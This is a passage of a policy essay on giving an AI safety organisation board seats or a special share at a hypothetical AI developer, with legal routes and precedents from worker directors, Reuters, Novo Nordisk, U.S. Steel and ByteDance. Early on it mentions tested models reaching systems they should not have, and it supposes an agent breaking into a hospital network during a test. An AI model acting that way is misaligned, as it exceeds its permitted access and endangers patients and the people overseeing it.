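Bristol-Myers Squibb's prosecutors got a better result by reserving a veto over the appointment, and the company appointed Louis Freeh, a former FBI director. Wells Fargo's regulator gained a different advantage by also banning the bank from growing until it had improved its oversight. The ban lasted more than seven years, until June 2025. A similar order might limit the computing power an AI developer could use for training until its board met certain conditions.

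Stockholders can also win changes to a board by suing. In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a stockholder lawsuit over the two 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and chose that director itself.

An AI developer could plausibly end up in such a case. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models being tested reached systems they should not have. Suppose a Pelham agent breaks into a hospital's network during a test and prosecutors open an investigation. As part of a settlement, Pelham could agree to give Dunmore a special share, subject to any stockholder vote the new share needs.

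Prosecutors may not want to give a private organisation so much power, since it could look like favouritism. They could avoid this by publishing criteria and letting any qualified organisation apply, or by letting Pelham choose from a list. Most settlements also end after a few years, so Dunmore should make sure its right is in the charter, where it would remain in force after the settlement ended.

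### Which legislature could require it

California would find it hard to decide who sits on the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both have their headquarters in San Francisco but are incorporated in Delaware. American courts follow the internal-affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations between a company, its directors and its stockholders.

Delaware's Supreme Court applied this doctrine strictly in *VantagePoint v. Examen* in 2005. Examen was a Delaware company that did most of its business in California. An investor who opposed a merger claimed the right to a separate vote on it under a Californian law that covers some out-of-state companies with close ties to California. Delaware law gave the investor no such vote, and the court held that only Delaware law applied.

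In 2018 California passed SB 826, which required women on the boards of listed companies based in the state, wherever they had incorporated. Each company needed at least one female director by the end of 2019. By the end of 2021 it needed two if its board had five members, and three if it had six or more. The state could fine a company $100,000 for a first violation and $300,000 for each later one. Governor Jerry Brown signed the law but admitted that its legal flaws might prove fatal. Joseph Grundfest, a law professor at Stanford, argued that under the internal-affairs doctrine it would apply to very few companies, because most of California's large listed companies are incorporated in Delaware.

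In May 2022 a Los Angeles judge struck down SB 826 for a different reason, ruling that it treated people differently because of their sex and so breached the equal protection guarantee in California's constitution. She did not have to decide whether California may set rules for the boards of Delaware companies, so that question remains open. Although the state had never fined anyone, the share of board seats held by women at the affected companies roughly doubled in about three years. Pressure from investors probably explains part of the rise.

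A law reserving seats for safety directors would not classify people by sex or race, so it would avoid the problem that ended SB 826. A California law would still face objections under the internal-affairs doctrine. Delaware could pass one without that difficulty, but companies can reincorporate elsewhere, as The Trade Desk did. Delaware gets a large part of its revenue from companies incorporated there.

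Congress is in a much stronger position because federal law overrides state company law. Congress already requires listed companies to have audit committees of independent directors, and it has put government-appointed directors on the boards of a few companies it created. A federal agency probably could not impose the right without new legislation. In December 2024 a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's rule that companies disclose the diversity of their boards, holding that the Securities and Exchange Commission had exceeded its powers by approving it.

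### Constitutional objections to a compulsory right

The oldest objection to imposing the right by law is that a corporation's charter is a contract, which a state cannot rewrite. The US Supreme Court ruled this in 1819 in a case about Dartmouth College. New Hampshire had enlarged the college's board of trustees from 12 to 21 in 1816 and let the governor appoint the new members. States responded to the ruling by reserving a power to change the charters they granted in future. Delaware has reserved this power, so its legislature could probably impose new rules even on existing companies. The ban on states impairing contracts does not apply to Congress.

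Pelham could also object that Dunmore is a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest, calling it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The comparison is not exact, because Dunmore would choose directors for one company rather than write rules for an industry. A law would be safer from this objection if a public agency approved each appointing body and could reject its candidates. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme that relied on a private company's calculations, partly because a federal agency kept the final say.

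Stockholders might claim that the government had taken their property without compensation. They would probably cite a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farm owners' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their land. Appointing a director does not involve entering anyone's land, however, and legislatures have often changed stockholders' voting rights without paying them. The claim would be stronger if Dunmore could appoint a majority, because stockholders would then lose control of the company.

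Finally, a developer might argue that forcing it to accept directors who disagree with it violates its freedom of speech and association. Courts have accepted similar arguments from private clubs and campaign groups, but businesses have had less success. The argument might be stronger for a company whose models generate text and images, especially if the new directors could decide what those models may produce.

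Congress could avoid most of these problems by offering something in return. For example, it could limit the damages a developer has to pay after an accident if the developer has given an approved safety organisation board seats. Developers that did not want the directors could decline. California considered a related bargain in 2025 in SB 813. Approved private bodies would have certified AI developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court, but the bill stalled. However, such an offer might attract the most careful companies and leave out the ones that most need a check.

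### Bills and proposals in 2025 and 2026

The main proposals in Congress in September 2026 concentrated on government agencies rather than on boards.

| Proposal | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Draft from Senate negotiators | A duty of care for AI companies, federal power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws |
| Senate disclosure bill | Disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission |
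| Bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A ban on artificial superintelligence and a new federal agency to oversee advanced AI |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the negotiators' draft, and *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes the disclosure bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (PBS News, 2026) gives the terms of the third bill.

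Proposals to change who sits on boards mostly come from the older campaign for worker directors. Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act, first introduced in 2018, would require companies with revenue above $1 billion to obtain a federal charter and let employees elect at least 40% of their directors. The federal charter would avoid the internal-affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs how a company is run. In 2019 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a share of 45%. Either plan would cover the largest AI developers, but staff, whose pay and shares often depend on fast growth, would choose these directors.

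On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Senate leaders a joint letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories included several AI safety organisations: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws, but not for seats on any company's board.

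They have good reasons to put a federal standard ahead of board seats. A federal standard would bind every developer in the country, while Dunmore's directors could restrain only Pelham. A campaign for board seats could also make the signatories seem to want power for themselves, which would weaken their case for regulation. But Congress may take years to act, and Pelham's founders could grant Dunmore the right next month.

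## What outside-appointed directors have achieved in other industries

Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders proposed worker directors for American companies. Many European boards already have worker directors, and economists have measured the effects of having them. The evidence on directors appointed by governments, trusts and foundations is much weaker. It consists mostly of histories of individual companies, which cannot show what would have happened under an ordinary board.

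### Worker directors in Germany

German stock corporations have an executive board that runs the company and a supervisory board that appoints, monitors and can dismiss the executives. Until 1994, workers elected a third of the supervisory board at almost every stock corporation. A reform then ended this right at companies that incorporated on or after August 10, 1994, unless they had more than 500 employees. Older companies had to keep their worker directors.

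*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) compares companies that incorporated in the two years before the cut-off with those that did so in the two years after. Politicians had agreed on the rule only weeks in advance, so owners had little chance to time their incorporation to suit themselves, and the paper finds no sign that they did. It also makes the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules had not changed, to help check that any difference came from the worker directors and not from the companies' ages.

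The worker directors had no detectable effect on pay. Depending on the estimate, pay was 0.4% to 2.3% higher at companies that had them, which could easily be chance, and the main comparison rules out a gain of more than about 4%. Workers' share of the company's income did not rise either.

Investment did not fall at the companies with worker directors, contrary to a 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that workers with board seats would use up a company's assets and make it hard to raise money. Fixed assets per worker were over 50% higher at these companies, although the estimate is very imprecise. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) describes the same result more cautiously, as slightly higher capital per worker "if anything".

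### Norway, Finland and France

Norwegian companies have a single board, which brings worker directors closer to daily decisions. Workers can demand one seat once a company has 30 employees, and at least two once it has 50. Blandhol, Mogstad and colleagues (2020), in *Do Employees Benefit from Worker Representation on Corporate Boards?*, compared companies just above and just below the 30-employee threshold. Hourly pay was 0.9% lower in the companies just above it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

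This is a fairly weak test, because many workers do not use the right. Among companies that had stayed on the same side of the threshold for two years, the share of workers with a representative on the board rose only from about 8% to 16% across the threshold. But pay also showed no significant change at companies that adopted worker directors for the first time between 2006 and 2012.

The Norwegian study also shows how easily board seats can be credited with effects that have other causes. People who moved to a company with worker directors gained 4.3% more in pay than former colleagues who moved to a company without them. The advantage disappeared once the study controlled for company size and union membership. Comparisons of AI developers could mislead in the same way. If Anthropic's models caused fewer accidents than a rival's, its trust might be the reason, but founders who wanted such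 a trust may also have hired more careful staff.

Finland gave workers weaker formal powers and got somewhat better results. A 1991 law let workers at companies with at least 150 employees demand representation, and left the details to negotiation. If negotiations failed, workers could choose 20% of the members of either the board or a management body, whichever the company preferred. Most companies set up an advisory council instead. Even representatives with full seats had no say in hiring, dismissing or paying managers.

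Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared companies above and below the 150-employee threshold before and after the law. Output per worker at the larger companies rose about 7% relative to the smaller ones. The annual rate of involuntary job loss fell by about two percentage points, or 14%, during a deep recession. The researchers think better communication explains these gains. The representatives they interviewed saw their role as sharing information and did not believe they had direct power over decisions.

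France is a useful check because its unions and employers get on much worse. A 2015 law extended worker directors to companies with at least 1,000 employees, which generally had to give workers one or two board seats. *A Seat at the Table* (Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke, 2025) found no clear effect on wages, but fewer workers left their jobs and companies used fewer temporary contracts, without any harm to company performance.

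### What small effects do and do not imply for safety

These studies give little reason to expect much from a few seats. Jäger and Schoefer's first explanation for the small effects is that worker directors are almost always a minority, so shareholders' directors can outvote them. Pelham's other five directors could normally outvote two from the Dunmore Institute in the same way.

The studies also found no sign that worker directors ruined the German, Finnish and French companies. This weakens the common objection that outside directors will ruin a company if they do not share its investors' interests. But worker directors want their employer to survive and grow, while a director from an AI safety organisation may be willing to accept large losses.

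A minority of safety directors could still achieve something. Jäger and Schoefer note that many European workers already had informal influence, and that unions and labour laws may have dealt with problems worker directors would otherwise have tackled. AI safety organisations have fewer other ways to influence a developer. The studies also mainly measured pay, jobs and company performance. The measure closest to safety was sickness in the Finnish data, which showed no effect.

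Even a good study could miss a large effect on rare disasters. If safety directors halved a company's yearly risk of a serious accident from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would expect about ten accidents over ten years at 100 ordinary companies and five at 100 companies with safety directors. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance, and there are far fewer than 200 frontier developers to study.

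Finland's results suggest that a director without much power can still help by bringing information that managers lack or would prefer not to hear. In a theoretical model by Lyon-Caen, employee directors raise a company's value only if they know enough, and they need to know more when the outside directors are better. On this reasoning, Dunmore's directors would be most useful on a board that understood little about AI.

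Like Dunmore's directors, worker directors have full votes, and shareholders do not choose them. But thousands of employees elect worker directors, most of whom work at the company themselves and so hear about problems directly. Dunmore's directors would depend much more on what managers told them. European worker directors also get their seats by law, whereas Dunmore would have to bargain for its own. Anthropic's employees have a much narrower role, since they vote only if the company challenges the trust's choice for one seat.

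### American presidents' appointees

The US government has several times appointed directors to the boards of private companies with a public purpose, always as a minority.

| Company | Seats the president filled | Special powers of the appointees | How the arrangement ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific Railroad | 5 of 20 from 1864 | A place on every committee and a direct line to the government | A new company took over the bankrupt railway in 1897 |
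| Comsat | 3 of 15 | None | Congress lifted the special rules on its ownership in 2000, and Lockheed Martin bought it |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | 5 of 18 at each | None | The president stopped filling the seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in 2008 |

The U.S. government's appointees to Union Pacific's board had the best terms. The government was lending the company money and giving it land to build part of the first railway across the continent. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1864 put at least one government director on each committee and let the government directors inspect the whole line. It also required them to answer the Secretary of the Interior's questions and pass on anything the department ought to know. But Union Pacific's board decided how much to pay them for their time.

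Union Pacific's government directors failed to prevent one of the worst business scandals of the nineteenth century. The company's leading shareholders also owned a construction firm, Crédit Mobilier, and used it to overcharge the railway for building the line. A federal commission later estimated the insiders' profit at $23.3 million. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Credit Mobilier Investigation* of 1873 examined claims that Oakes Ames, a congressman and one of the scheme's leaders, had bribed colleagues with Crédit Mobilier shares. The House censured James Brooks, a congressman and government director of Union Pacific, who had obtained shares and put them in his son-in-law's name.

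The government directors could see much of what the company did and report it, but they could not stop a contract that the other fifteen directors wanted. Their reports helped only if someone in Washington acted on them. Cleveland's *Special Message* of 1886 sent the Senate copies of all the reports since the first appointments, which senators had asked for. Their request suggests that few senators had been reading the reports as they came out.

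Comsat's appointees had less leverage. The company ran America's part of a global satellite network from the 1960s. U.S. Congress' *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, part of its founding law, describes a for-profit company that would not be a government agency. Under the amended *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, the president appointed three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's consent.

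These seats were largely a political bargain. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) calls the law a compromise between giving the network to the telephone companies and excluding them from it. Lee Loevinger, then head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, recalls in COMSAT History's *Lee Loevinger* that when the bill was stuck in the Senate, he suggested that the president appoint some of the directors. He thought the idea had probably done as much as anything to break the deadlock.

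The law did not require Comsat's three presidential appointees to do anything different from the other directors. The first three already had demanding jobs, as chairman of General Motors, president of the University of California and head of America's main trade union federation. The government influenced Comsat mainly through its regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, so it is hard to identify anything the presidential appointees added.

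Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, which gives the lenders money to make more loans. The president appointed five directors to each board for one-year terms. The law required the five to include people from home building, mortgage lending and real estate, industries that gain when more people borrow. Another of the five had to come from a group that represented consumers or supported housing for poorer people. The appointees owed shareholders the same duties as the other directors.

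Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both had to correct their reported earnings by billions of dollars after accounting scandals in 2003 and 2004, and there is little sign that the directors appointed by the president had objected to the accounts. The Bush administration thought that directors should answer to shareholders while a stronger regulator protected the public. It stopped filling the president's seats on the boards in 2004, and Congress abolished them in July 2008. The government took control of both companies that September.

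The seats for appointed directors at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were empty during the riskiest lending of 2005 to 2007, so the two companies are a poor test of whether such directors can prevent a financial collapse. The record before 2004 is more useful. Short terms made it easy to use the seats to reward political allies, and the appointees had no staff and no separate duty to the public.

Dunmore would also choose a few directors at a profit-making company whose decisions affect everyone but, unlike a president, it would have no regulators, prosecutors or public money to back them up. It could, however, choose people for their knowledge of AI, keep them through a change of government and pay attention to what they reported. Union Pacific's failure is the most worrying precedent, because its government directors had the committee places and access that Dunmore would want. They lacked independent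 pay and a veto over major contracts.

### The share that protects Reuters

The Reuters news agency tried to protect its independence with a special share when it went public in 1984. The Reuters Founders Share Company holds this share, and its only task is to protect principles from 1941 that require the agency to stay free from bias and never pass into the hands of any one interest or faction. The share is now part of the structure of Thomson Reuters, the agency's parent since 2008.

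The share does not let its holder appoint any of Thomson Reuters' directors. The holder can veto changes to certain parts of the company's constitution. If an outsider it has not approved acquires 15% of the voting shares or seeks to control 30%, the holder also gets enough extra votes to defeat the outsider.

Several outside groups help choose the Founders Share Company's own directors. A nomination committee proposes candidates, and the sitting directors appoint them. The company's chair leads the committee and selects three other directors to join it. The remaining members include two judges from the European Court of Human Rights, representatives of press associations in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and two people from Thomson Reuters. Dunmore could use a similar committee, although the Founders Share Company's directors still partly choose their own successors because they have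 the final say.

The greatest test came in 2007, when the Canadian company Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company would own more than half of the combined business, which seemed to break the rule against control by a single interest. The Founders Share Company made an exception for the family, whose holding company promised to support the principles. Pehr Gyllenhammar, the Founders Share Company's chairman, explained that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters were too weak to survive.

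That may have been the right decision, and Reuters remains a respected news agency. But its protector accepted an exception to its own central rule when the company needed a stronger owner. An AI safety organisation could face the same argument if a developer were running out of money and a buyer with weaker safety standards offered to save it.

The Reuters share closely resembles the one Dunmore would hold, because it carries great power for a stated purpose and almost no financial value. It gives much weaker protection against gradual decline. If Thomson Reuters' board slowly let standards slip without changing the constitution or the company's ownership, the Founders Share Company could complain but could not replace the directors.

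### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation, a Danish charity, can replace directors of Novo Nordisk, the drug company that makes Ozempic and Wegovy. It holds about 28% of the company's capital but about 77% of the votes, because its shares carry extra votes.

In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen sharply. The company announced in May that its chief executive would leave. Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chairs the foundation and once ran the company, began to attend board meetings as an observer.

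The board wanted to add some new directors and keep several existing ones, but the foundation wanted faster and wider change. On October 21, after the two sides failed to agree, the company announced that its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors would leave. On November 14, shareholders elected the foundation's candidates, with Sørensen as the new chair. The employee-elected directors kept their seats.

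The change took less than four weeks. Other shareholders could object, but they lacked the votes to stop it. Lund's board also saw that resistance was pointless, so the foundation did not have to force anyone out. This is good evidence that an appointing body with firm control can act quickly, even at one of Europe's most valuable companies.

The foundation's action is much weaker evidence that such a body would put safety ahead of profit. The foundation acted because the company's business was doing badly, and its own income depends largely on the company. Its board also chooses most of its own members, and Sørensen now chairs both organisations. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar financial interest and an even greater overlap with the company it controls. Dunmore would probably own no valuable shares in Pelham, which would make it more independent but less able to persuade investors that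 it wanted the company to succeed.

Foundations like this are common in Denmark, so researchers can compare many companies. The economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2018 that Danish companies owned by foundations replaced their managers less often and survived longer than other companies. Foundation ownership may explain the difference, but founders who give their companies to a foundation may already have built unusually stable businesses.

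### The US government's share in U.S. Steel

Governments have used special shares to protect national interests since at least the 1980s, when Britain kept them in companies it was privatising, such as the engine maker Rolls-Royce. The United States obtained its most prominent one in June 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for about $14.9 billion. President Trump, who could have blocked the purchase on national security grounds, made the share a condition of his approval.

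The single share carries no right to dividends. It lets the government appoint one independent director. The company also needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its name, cut promised investment, send jobs or production abroad, or close certain plants, among other things. The charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments after he leaves office.

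The government soon used its new influence. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers there. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company's chief executive that Trump would use the share to block the plan. The company dropped it within days.

U.S. Steel is a Delaware company, so Pelham could give Dunmore a similar share. In the Granite City dispute, the consent rights were far more useful than the board seat, because one director could only have argued against the plan, whereas the president could forbid it. This supports giving Dunmore consent rights as well as seats.

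The dispute also shows how a share created for one purpose can serve another. The government justified its powers on national security grounds, but keeping a particular plant busy can also please voters. If a president held a similar share in Pelham, officials could use it to protect jobs at a data centre or reward a friendly customer. Dunmore would not need to win elections, but it could still use a safety veto to pursue other goals.

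### The Chinese state's seat at a ByteDance subsidiary

China's government has made political control much more explicit. In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies paid 2 million yuan (about $300,000) for 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. One of the three was a fund connected to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates and censors the internet. The subsidiary holds important licences for ByteDance's Chinese video and news apps, but ByteDance has said the subsidiary has no role in running TikTok outside China.

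The state company's 1% stake gave it the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet regulation and propaganda. The *Financial Times* later reported that the deal also gave the state a say over business strategy and investment, and power over content on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. State bodies have since taken similar small stakes in parts of Alibaba and Tencent.

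The legal tool is similar to the one Dunmore would use at Pelham. In both cases, a holder with almost no money at stake chooses a director to represent concerns that ordinary investors might neglect. The state would also describe its aim as protecting the public from harmful content. But the other two directors have good reason to listen to the state's appointee even when they can outvote that person, because Chinese regulators can fine the company, remove its apps or withdraw its licences.

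Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the seat has changed any decisions, since Chinese internet companies already had to follow the censors' orders. The seat's main use may be to give officials early warning of the company's plans. A safety organisation would value the same early warning, but Pelham's customers might worry about who else would receive the information.

Pelham could write its charter to make this sort of misuse harder. Besides limiting Dunmore's consent rights to listed safety decisions, the charter could require Dunmore to publish its reasons each time it used one, and suspend the share's powers if a government, a political party or a rival company gained control of Dunmore. A determined government could still put pressure on Dunmore in private, but would find it harder to use the share openly for its own ends.
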